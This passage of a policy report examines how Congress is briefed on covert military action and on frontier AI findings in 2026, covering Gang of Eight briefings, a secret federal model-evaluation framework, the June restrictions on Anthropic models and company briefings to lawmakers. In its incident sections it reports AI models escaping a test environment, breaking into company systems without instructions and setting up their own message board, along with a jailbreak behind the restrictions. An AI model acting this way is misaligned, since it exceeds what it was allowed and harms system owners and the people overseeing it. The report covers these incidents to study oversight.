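Five days later, officials held a briefing for about a dozen Republican senators and no Democrats. Warner said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had personally promised him the Justice Department's legal opinion the week before. *Warner Blasts Trump Administration for Holding Partisan National Security Briefing* (Office of Mark Warner, 2025) quotes him as saying that decisions about military force are "not the private property of one political party". Semafor's *Congress bristles at limited briefings on boat strikes* (2025) reported objections from members of both parties.

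Rubio and Hegseth first briefed top lawmakers together on 5 November, more than two months after the boat strikes began, according to OPB's *Rubio, Hegseth brief lawmakers on boat strikes as frustration grows* (2025). Until then, members had complained that they had not been given the legal basis for the strikes or a secret list of targets. The strikes were public, and the president announced many of them, so withholding the legal argument did not protect the element of surprise.

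Also in early November, Rubio told legislators in a classified briefing that the United States lacked legal authority to invade Venezuela and oust its president, Nicolás Maduro, and that doing so would carry major risks. Hours later, the Senate narrowly rejected a resolution that would have blocked an attack. Two people who attended the briefing described his remarks to *The Washington Post*, whose story *The Philadelphia Inquirer* published as "Trump administration misled Congress before Maduro raid, Democrats say" (2026).

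US forces seized Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Rubio called Warner after the raid had begun but did not reach him. Key members received a short written notice late that morning. The Gang of Eight attended a fuller briefing two days later, led by Rubio, Hegseth and three other senior officials, Michigan Public reported.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Rubio had "absolutely lied to Congress". Rubio replied that members had asked about an invasion, and that this was instead a law enforcement operation with military support. That does not answer Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, who said he had asked whether the military build-up would lead to attacks on Venezuelan territory and that Rubio had said no.

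Rubio gave a better defence at a Senate hearing later in January. He said the raid did not become a realistic option until late December, when talks with Maduro had failed, and even then it depended on several conditions being right at once. The months of rehearsal were partly meant to find out whether the raid was possible. If his account is right, his November assurances may have been true when he gave them. But senators had voted with those assurances in mind, and the administration did not correct the assurances when its plans changed. Susan Collins, a Republican who had considered supporting the November resolution before voting against it, said Congress should have heard about the operation earlier.

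Rubio told the same hearing that someone had leaked the plan beforehand, and that publishing it could have led to deaths or forced the government to cancel the mission. He identified the source as a Pentagon contractor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was 'trigger-based operation'*. This supports his fear of leaks but not Trump's explanation that Congress was the problem, since nobody had told Congress about the plan and it therefore could not have leaked it.

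On the day of the raid, Rubio also argued that officials could not call members to say "We may do this at some point in the next 15 days" (The Washington Times, 2026). Less than two months later, he told the Gang of Eight about a possible attack on Iran before the president had ordered it.

### The war on Iran

The 24 February briefing was better than earlier ones because leaders of both parties spent about an hour hearing about a possible attack before it happened. The Washington Examiner relayed a report that Rubio tried to telephone all eight members just before the strikes and reached everyone but Himes. Gringlas (2026) reported in *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* that the armed services committees heard only after the strikes had started.

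But Rubio did not mention removing Iran's leadership, which was the most important option. On 18 February General Dan Caine, the president's top military adviser, had set out choices ranging from a limited strike to a campaign to topple Iran's government. *How Trump decided to go to war* (Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reported that he warned of a high risk of American casualties in the larger campaign. Rubio argued to the eight that Israel was determined to act and that Iran would retaliate against US bases whoever struck first, so the United States might as well join in. Some Democrats thought this argument was circular.

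The eight did not depend entirely on Rubio. Trump had said publicly of regime change in Iran that it "seems like that would be the best thing that could happen", so a member could have asked whether he intended to bring it about. But the omission would have made it harder to see which other questions mattered. Before the first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the CIA had written several scenarios for what might follow his death, including his replacement by someone keener on nuclear weapons.

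Members could do little with what they heard. After the briefing, Schumer publicly urged the administration to "make its case" to the country. Other legislators were already preparing resolutions to stop or prevent a war, including Republicans Thomas Massie and Rand Paul, who were not among the eight. They could act because the threat of war was public. Earlier in the year, a resolution on Venezuela had failed after some Republicans who had helped it advance changed their minds, which suggests that a lack of information was not the only obstacle.

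After the attack, Himes said everything he had heard from the administration, before and since, confirmed that this was "a war of choice with no strategic endgame". Rubio said the administration had complied fully with the law and added, "We just can't notify 535 people" (NOTUS). Critics mainly objected that Congress had not voted to authorise the war, and few had asked him to notify all 535 members before the bombing.

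In July 2026, military action against Iran resumed after a ceasefire of several months. Trump told Congress in a formal letter that the action had restarted the previous week, according to CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*.

Voters reacted more strongly than Congress did. Curlee (2026) recounts in *After Good Faith* that Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and that nearly three in four voters told pollsters the war was a major factor. She writes that the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned the president about it. It is unclear whether anyone passed that warning to the eight before the war.

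### Whether briefed leaders share the responsibility

Congress intended the president to consult the Gang of Eight as well as inform it. According to the report accompanying the 1980 law, consulting congressional leaders would "share the President's burden on difficult decisions". Supporters think this benefits both sides, because the president hears from experienced politicians outside the administration, those politicians have a chance to stop a mistake, and the country is less divided if an operation goes wrong.

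Critics argue that the leaders take on responsibility for decisions they cannot change. Officials have used briefings to spread responsibility like this. The Bush White House defended its surveillance programme by citing the number of briefings it had given, and Gonzales claimed that the leaders had consented. According to the Senate committee's 2014 report, Hayden told a group of foreign ambassadors that every committee member had been fully briefed on the interrogations, and that "This is America's program." By then, several senators had written to him to object.

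The criticism is strongest where members had neither enough information to judge a programme nor permission to seek advice. Rockefeller's letter was a sensible response to that position because it recorded that he had heard about the surveillance but had not endorsed it. However, it did more to protect his reputation than the people whose calls the agency intercepted. Pelosi's case is harder because, even if the CIA misled her in 2002, she knew about waterboarding by early 2003 and did not write her own protest.

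Some members may prefer restricted briefings. A leader who hears about a risky programme in secret can claim to have been consulted if it succeeds, or say that the restrictions prevented them from acting if it fails. Colleagues cannot easily check either claim. A wider briefing makes such claims harder to make, because other members will remember what officials said and who objected.

The best defence of a small briefing is that it can save lives. Panetta told the Senate in 2009 that where disclosure would put lives at risk, it might be prudent to tell only the leaders of the two committees, according to the Congressional Research Service. This argument makes sense for a rescue or a raid, when a careless remark could alert the enemy and the danger passes once the troops are home. It is less convincing for the surveillance and interrogation programmes, which ran for more than four years before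 the full committees learned about them. The risk that terrorists would adapt if they learned of either programme was a reason to keep the methods from the public, but it does not explain why a committee set up to handle such secrets could not hear about them.

By the late 2000s critics were calling restricted briefings "overused". Third Way, a think tank, said limiting notice to the leaders had left the committees "powerless to act as a body". Nobody outside government can measure overuse directly. The known cases give a biased picture because a restricted briefing that worked well, on an operation that stayed secret and caused no scandal, is unlikely to become public.

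The two long programmes under Bush do not fit the rare, short-term exception that Congress seems to have intended in 1980. In both cases the full committees learned the details only on the day the programme became public or later. They then held hearings, negotiated new laws and, in the case of interrogation, spent years reconstructing what had happened. The few leaders who already knew had not managed to do any of this alone.

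## How Congress learns about frontier AI in 2026

No law requires the executive branch to report AI findings to Congress the way it must report covert action. During 2026 the executive branch began reviewing frontier models before their release, restricted two of them on security grounds, and privately negotiated its testing rules with AI companies. To learn what officials had found, legislators had to rely on the companies, the press and whatever the administration chose to tell them.

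### An executive order with no report to Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks, 60 days to set up two things.

A classified benchmarking process measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Models above a certain threshold count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting several other officials, including the president's science and technology adviser.

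The other is a voluntary framework, designed with the developers. A company can use it to ask whether a model under development is covered, and to give the government access for up to 30 days. The order says it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

In the order, the 30 days come before the company gives the model to "other trusted partners", although press accounts usually describe them as a period before public release. The government helps choose these partners, which are supposed to use the model to protect critical infrastructure. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals and community banks as possible users of covered models, so a bank could be working with a model before any legislator has heard what the government's tests found.

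The order does not mention Congress. It directs officials to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" and creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, but it does not require a report to any congressional committee for either.

Officials could still choose to brief legislators. Classification is not much of an obstacle, since members need no clearance and committees have cleared staff. The intelligence committees might argue that they are already entitled to the NSA's test results because the NSA, as an intelligence agency, must keep them "fully and currently informed" of its intelligence activities. But it is doubtful that testing an American company's product with the company's consent is an intelligence activity. Even if it is, the NSA would largely decide which results to report. The results would also go to the intelligence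 committees, while much of the work on AI legislation happens elsewhere, such as in the Senate Commerce Committee.

The tests also cover only some of what a legislature might need to know. Of the four invented cases at the start of this report, only the model that finds software flaws unusually fast clearly falls within their scope. The order's benchmarks do not measure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The order also does not provide for inspecting how well a company protects its model weights, or require a company to report that a model broke into someone's computers. Congress could therefore miss the other three findings even if it received every assessment the order produces.

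### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order had classified the benchmarks but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official explaining that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

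That is a reason not to publish the document, but it doesn't explain why a congressional committee shouldn't have a copy. The next day, three people familiar with the discussions said that only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House declined to comment. Some legislators may have seen the framework privately, but there is no public account of this.

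Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House's AI model evaluation framework and sent back edits in late July, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026). Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others, attended a White House meeting about the framework on 4 August. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the administration had kept the framework private for national security reasons, to avoid outside input, or for some other reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

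People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) says that the framework covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. The closed-source condition excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. During the government's review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Various administration officials, rather than a single office, carry out the review.

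If several officials share the work, a congressional committee has no single person to summon, and each official can refer its questions to another. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. This would save the government from testing versions that the company later changes, but it would delay any warning about a model the company is already using internally. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that many earlier governance proposals also overlooked models in internal use, and that an unreleased model contributed to a serious hacking incident that summer.

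The order also says that government access will be subject to "nondisclosure requirements", which the framework was supposed to spell out. Without seeing the framework, legislators cannot tell whether officials promised the companies to keep test results from Congress or made an exception for Congress. Officials probably could not use such a promise to defeat a subpoena, but it would give them a convenient reason to refuse an informal request.

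Twenty-eight advocacy groups, from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that the government may have good reason to withhold some portions, but says policymakers need "full access" while writing AI legislation. The groups sent copies of the letter to the four party leaders in the Gang of Eight.

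The distinction between the framework and its sensitive portions is sound. Publishing the test questions could help a developer train its model to pass them, or show a foreign government what the NSA looks for. Disclosing which officials conduct the review, how a company can dispute the outcome, or whether Congress hears about it seems unlikely to cause similar harm.

The administration still had not released the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Legislators and their aides had also been able to freely read public reports on models from the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials had meanwhile told the unit to pause those reports while the order took effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing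 Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The June restrictions and the senators' letters

The administration had already acted on at least one secret AI finding. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

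The company and the department then negotiated in private for 18 days. Selected partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. The concern involved what was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Also on 26 June, after discussions with the administration, OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6.

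This account comes from a letter that five Democratic senators sent to six senior officials on 3 August, published by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). The senators acknowledged that the administration might have been responding to real dangers. But they argued that because the department had used export control powers delegated by Congress, it should keep Congress "fully apprised of its actions and procedures".

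They asked nine sets of questions and wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Among other things, they asked:

- which standards the administration used to decide that a model was too dangerous to release or export;
- which laws it relied on, including when it persuaded a company to modify a model by raising the prospect of penalties;
- which officials made these decisions;
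- how a company could present technical evidence or appeal;
- whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking.

Few of these questions require anyone to reveal how the jailbreak worked, and the classified annex would have covered any that did. A short delay in describing an unrepaired weakness is reasonable, but the case for delay is much weaker here because the government had lifted its restrictions more than a month before the senators wrote.

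*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) lists Warner, a member of the Gang of Eight, among the signatories. Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the effort, sits on the Senate's intelligence and armed services committees, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). If officials had briefed the eight thoroughly on the June restrictions, Warner would probably not have needed to ask who was responsible for them. But he may have known some of the answers and wanted the administration to give them publicly.

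Other letters suggest that members of both parties lacked a reliable source. A House letter on the website of Rep. Latta, an Ohio Republican, says that the White House had "reportedly" opposed Anthropic's proposal to expand access to an earlier version of Mythos, and that unauthorised users had "reportedly" reached the model through an outside vendor. Members sometimes cite the press in public letters because they cannot cite a secret briefing. Still, a legislator from the president's party should be able to call the White House and confirm its position on who may use a company's product.

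In June, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the committee to question the Treasury and commerce secretaries at a hearing on AI policy (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). But Democrats were in the minority in both chambers, so they could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena themselves.

The framework was still secret on 6 October, a month after the deadline in the senators' August letter. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Warren and Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, wrote to ask how far the industry had influenced the framework. A press release carried by Targeted News Service accused the administration of "accommodating the interests of Big Tech CEOs" at the expense of safety.

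### Briefings by the companies

Some of the most sensitive information reached Congress directly from the developers. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. In May members watched a live demonstration of Mythos, a model Anthropic had released only to selected users. Democrats also requested a classified session.

The April briefings were for aides, who are usually excluded from Gang of Eight briefings. The aides heard from two companies separately, so they could compare the accounts. But Homeland Security is only one of several committees interested in frontier AI, and its staff had no right to information that either company wanted to withhold.

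The committee could decide whom to admit and what to ask, but the companies decided what to disclose because no federal law required them to brief Congress. A company has particular control over a live demonstration because it picks the task, probably one it has rehearsed. Members see one model succeed or fail at that task. The demonstration may teach legislators without technical training more about what a model can do than a written report would, but it shows them little about how often the model fails, how well the company protects the weights, or what a newer model can do that the company has not shown anyone.

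A company that presents an impressive capability may attract customers and strengthen a request for government help, but one that discloses a security weakness, or an incident it failed to report, could face lawsuits and regulation. Legislators who rely on voluntary briefings will therefore probably learn more about capabilities than about mistakes.

Legislators could learn about the AI incidents of July and August from public disclosures. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without instructions to do so. Anthropic then said its models had broken into other companies' systems three times, and Meta disclosed a similar case. PULSE's *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a page on a news aggregator, lists an early August Reuters headline about a House panel's request for a briefing on the OpenAI breach. The breach was already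 public when the panel made its request. Legislators could also read the UK AI Security Institute's disclosure of 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in British government tests.

The framework does not require public reports of incidents, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), and as of September Congress had passed no law on incident reporting. State laws would not have covered what happened at Hugging Face. The European Union's AI Act does require providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

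On 16 September, a group of advocacy organisations wrote to the Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do" (ARI, 2026). This somewhat overstates the problem, since some members had seen Mythos in use and some aides had received classified briefings. The letter's complaint that voluntary disclosure reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" is harder to dispute.

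A few leaders have had informal access to AI executives. On 29 September Speaker Mike Johnson, one of the Gang of Eight, had lunch at the White House with Trump, several cabinet members, and executives including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Roll Call reported that Johnson afterwards praised the industry's statement of principles and its "robust internal controls" but did not commit to legislating. Trump and the executives signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, under which each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. A leader who hears about safety this way may learn a great deal, but mostly from people who would prefer not to be regulated.

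### New limits on what companies may tell Congress

The new Democratic majorities will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027. On 20 November Trump signed an order that requires federal contractors to tell the administration about congressional inquiries into their work with the executive branch, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026). The order could make companies more reluctant to cooperate with Congress.

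Contractors must also withhold any communications that the White House or an agency considers protected by executive privilege, the doctrine that lets presidents keep some internal discussions confidential. A contractor that refuses could lose its contracts and be barred from new ones, though the penalties are not automatic. Higham (2026) reports in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* that the order also covers subcontractors and applies to pending requests.

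The order would cover any frontier AI developer with a federal contract, though nothing in press accounts of it singles out AI companies. It refers broadly to a contractor's "communications or work with the executive branch", which seems to include giving the government a model to test. If so, a committee that asked a developer what the NSA had told it about a model would in effect be asking the White House too.

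Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, argues that contractors must now choose between risking the survival of their business and facing contempt proceedings in Congress later. Most will probably worry more about the immediate threat to their business. A large developer that earns most of its revenue from private customers might be more willing to take that risk than a specialised defence contractor.

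A Justice Department opinion of 10 August may also help the administration keep its dealings with the companies secret. It extends executive privilege to some confidential communications between a president or his direct advisers and people outside government, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *DOJ’s Office of Legal Counsel Memo on Executive Privilege* (2026). The administration could try to apply the privilege to advice from AI executives, perhaps including their edits to the framework. It would be harder to apply to a test result, because that is a fact about a product, not advice to the president. Such opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind the courts.

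### What the bills would change

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, September 2026). The debate over the leading bills has mostly been about who should regulate AI companies, and much less about what the regulator should tell Congress.

Warner's bill is the most specific about reporting. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. The deadlines in the right-hand column come from Roll Call's account of the bill.

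| Information | Who gets it now | What Warner's bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a new model before release | The government, if the developer volunteers | The board, at least 45 days before release |
| A safety or security incident | No federal requirement to report it | A report within 30 days |
| An incident that poses an imminent threat to national security | No federal requirement to report it | A report within 72 hours |

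These duties would be a considerable improvement, because the government would no longer depend on a company's willingness to report its own failures. But the reports would go to the executive branch, not to Congress. If a model broke into a hospital's computers on 1 March, the company would have to report it by 31 March, or by 4 March if the threat to national security were imminent. Unless a further clause required the board to tell a congressional committee, Congress could wait as long to find out as it does now.

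The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The choice of agency affects what Congress is likely to learn. A civilian agency normally testifies in public to the committees that write commercial law, whereas the NSA answers largely in secret to the intelligence and armed services committees. But a civilian agency can also keep trade secrets confidential, and putting oversight there would not by itself entitle legislators to the agency's findings.

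Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley has separately called for mandatory national security testing before release. As with Warner's bill, mandatory tests would produce more findings for Congress to ask about, but whether Congress received them would depend on the reporting clauses.

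Cruz was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. He thought Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He said Congress must not legislate on AI "in a closed manner". The same principle would support giving his committee the framework, since it cannot sensibly decide whether to replace the administration's rules without reading them.

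Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. House members launched an AI safety caucus in November, which may help interested members share what they know across committees and parties. But a caucus is a voluntary group and lacks a committee's power to demand documents or testimony.

### What Congress is owed

Suppose that in February 2027 the NSA tests a new model and finds that it can break into most hospital networks. Officials may share the assessment with the developer and work with it to select a few hospitals for early access. The order does not require them to tell any congressional committee, and it sets no deadline if they decide to do so.

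Because the test is not a covert action, none of the safeguards in section 3093 would apply. The administration might choose to brief the Gang of Eight, but it could equally brief the four committee leaders, the members of one party, or nobody.

A committee chair who heard a rumour of a sensitive finding could ask the developer about it. If the developer were a federal contractor, it would have to inform the White House of the request, and officials there might tell it to withhold its communications with them. The chair could then issue a subpoena, but a court fight over privilege might last until after the model was off the market.

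Even a member who received the full assessment would have little guidance on sharing it. If it were classified, the chamber's existing rules would apply, and colleagues on other committees might struggle to establish a need to know. Those rules do not cover a company's unclassified secrets. The oath House members take, for example, mentions only classified information. A developer that shows a committee an unfixed weakness therefore has to either trust everyone in the room or persuade the government to classify the briefing, which would make it harder for members to use what they learn when writing laws.

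## How AI findings differ from covert action

Congress designed Gang of Eight briefings for operations that the government owns, that few people know about and that legislators do not vote on. Most AI findings differ on at least one of these points. The model still has some appeal, because some AI findings could hurt people if they became public, and Congress already has this group, drawn equally from both parties, to hear dangerous secrets. There is no well-documented leak from one of its briefings. Nobody prominent seems to have proposed a similar channel for AI findings.

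### Who owns the secret

The government plans and pays for a covert action and decides who hears about it, but an AI finding often begins inside a company. In May 2026, OpenAI agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a September Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks and kept quiet. A president cannot brief the Gang of Eight about such an incident until someone tells the government.

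The president also has little control over what a company tells other legislators. A company can generally describe its own model to anyone unless the government has classified the information. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief the administration and lawmakers on the company's next models in late July, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Before releasing one of them, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber capability. Under the company's rules, a model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A secret briefing on the same subject would have told the eight legislators much that was already public.

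Officials may classify information held by a company only if it meets the conditions in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The US government must own, produce or control the information, or have others produce it for the government. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as technology relating to national security, and officials must reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. They may not classify something to hide a violation of law, spare an organisation embarrassment or restrain competition.

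The National Security Agency's own test results would easily qualify for classification, because the government produces them. A company's internal test results are harder to classify, because the order ties "control" to an agency's authority to regulate access to the information, and a company that shows officials a document has not necessarily given them that authority. If a company concealed that its model had broken into someone's computers, officials could perhaps classify the technical details, but they could not classify the incident itself merely to spare the company embarrassment.

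Congress has gone further for a few technologies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Atomic Energy Act sets separate rules for nuclear "Restricted Data". The government reads that law as covering weapons information no matter who creates it, so a private physicist's calculations could be secret from the moment they exist. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government keep some private inventions secret, but only once somebody applies for a patent. No comparable statute covers AI. The export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June limited who could use two models, but did not classify what the company knew about them.

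Only trade-secret law therefore protects most company information, and it does little to keep that information from Congress. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets they learn at work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets from the public but expressly gives them no authority to withhold information from Congress. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), a federal appeals court refused to stop the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from giving a House subcommittee an oil company's confidential estimates of its gas reserves. The court did not accept that sending the estimates to Congress would necessarily make them public.

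A committee can therefore usually obtain commercial secrets that an agency already holds, if they concern a matter within the committee's jurisdiction. In the Justice Department's view, a request from an individual member has much less legal force, which is a problem for minority-party members who want to investigate on their own.

The weak legal protection for unclassified findings is also the best argument for telling very few people about them. An aide who leaks an unclassified trade secret does not risk losing a security clearance or being prosecuted under the secrecy laws, and the Constitution protects a member who reads it aloud in the chamber. A developer might reasonably feel safer briefing eight people than eighty. But this is an argument for a small group, not for the Gang of Eight in particular, since four members of a science committee would be a smaller group still.

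### How many people already know

The president can keep a covert action within a small part of the government. A frontier AI developer needs many employees to train and test a model, and it often hires outsiders to check the results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security firm Irregular, describes the firm's work with OpenAI on that model, which solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor. The UK government also tested the model.

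The people who make findings about AI models do not necessarily have security clearances. The June restrictions cut foreign employees off from Anthropic's models, and some of them presumably knew those models better than any official did. If the government classified a finding about a company's model, it might have to exclude the people who discovered it from further work on it.

Attackers can also target outside testers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached anything sensitive. But a developer that trusts an outside tester with its secrets already accepts some risk of this kind.

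In 1991, Congress expected a president to limit knowledge of a covert action as tightly in the executive branch as in Congress. That expectation could be adapted to AI by also considering how many of the AI company's employees, contractors and favoured customers know about a finding. If a bank has early access to a model under Executive Order 14409, it would be odd to tell the bank's computer security staff what the model can do but not the Senate Banking Committee.

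The number of people who know about a finding can be misleading, because hundreds may know that a model is good at hacking while only a handful know which training method made it so. Employees also have reasons to stay quiet that legislators lack, such as keeping their jobs and, often, protecting the value of their shares in the company. A legislator who learned that a company had pulled far ahead would have information worth a lot to investors. Legislators also regularly meet lobbyists from rival developers, although members of the Gang of Eight meet lobbyists too.

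### How long the secret lasts

A rescue mission needs secrecy only until the rescuers are home. Some other covert actions stay sensitive for decades because exposing them would endanger agents or embarrass a foreign government that helped. The time that AI findings need to stay secret varies at least as widely, as the four invented cases at the start of this report show.

| AI finding | Why disclosure could do harm | When that harm would end |
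|---|---|---|
| A model can guide a novice through making a pathogen | A full account of the test might serve as instructions | Possibly never |
| Hundreds of employees could copy a model's weights unnoticed | Thieves could exploit the weakness | When the company fixes it |
| A model broke into computers and the company told no one | Technical details might help other attackers | When the owners have repaired their systems |
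| An unreleased model finds software flaws unusually fast | Rivals and foreign services would learn how advanced it is | When the company releases it or a rival matches it |

The last kind of secret can expire quickly. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic had limited the model to selected partners because of the cybersecurity risk. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had caught up. It passed an average of 71.4% of the institute's expert-level security tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). GPT-5.5 also became the second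 model to complete a simulated attack of this kind. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute inferred the gains were not limited to one family of models.

If the president had told only the eight about Mythos Preview on 15 April, under the rules for covert action, the first 180-day review would have been due on 12 October. By then GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview and OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-6 Astra. The other committee members would have waited six months for information that was out of date after one month.

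A short lead can still be worth protecting, because criminals and hostile governments do not automatically gain a capability when a second American company matches it, and defenders can use the interval to repair their systems. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August, in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, warned that Chinese models were "rapidly narrowing" the gap. A narrowing gap makes a lead more valuable while it lasts, but it also gives Congress less time to respond. Legislators who learn about a capability only when it is widespread have missed the period in which a new law might have prepared for it.

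The senators also described a harm from secrecy that covert action seldom causes. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to shut off its models, nobody could have kept the action itself secret, because customers everywhere noticed immediately, but they did not know the reason for it. The senators feared that companies and allied governments would turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without explanation. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI developer, already under US trade restrictions, roughly doubled after the suspension, though the timing does not prove that the suspension caused the rise.

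### A capability reported without the method

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, reports the results of a much harder test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security controls than the one Mythos Preview defeated, and the institute did not deliberately plant a way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

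Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore does not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company.

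A legislator doesn't need to know how the models got in to understand all of this, including the reasons for caution. The results could help legislators decide whether hospitals need more money for computer security, or whether developers should have to test models before release, without giving anyone instructions for an attack.

Publishing the results also informed people who could act on them. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. If the institute had told only eight members of Parliament, the people who run company networks would have had no new reason to check them.

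This case was fairly easy because the network was a simulation, so the institute did not have to name a real organisation with a weakness. OpenAI had also already announced that Astra might have a critical cyber capability, so the results did not reveal a secret model to its competitors. Separating the finding from the method would protect less if the finding were that a particular model could help make a pathogen. Naming the model would tell a would-be attacker which one to try, so it might be wise to wait to name it until the developer had strengthened its safeguards. Even in that case, a committee could hear that a model on the market had failed a biological safety test without learning the model's name or seeing any of the test questions.

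### METR's redacted assessment

METR's assessment of Anthropic is a better example of information that someone might have good reason not to publish. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team saw data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

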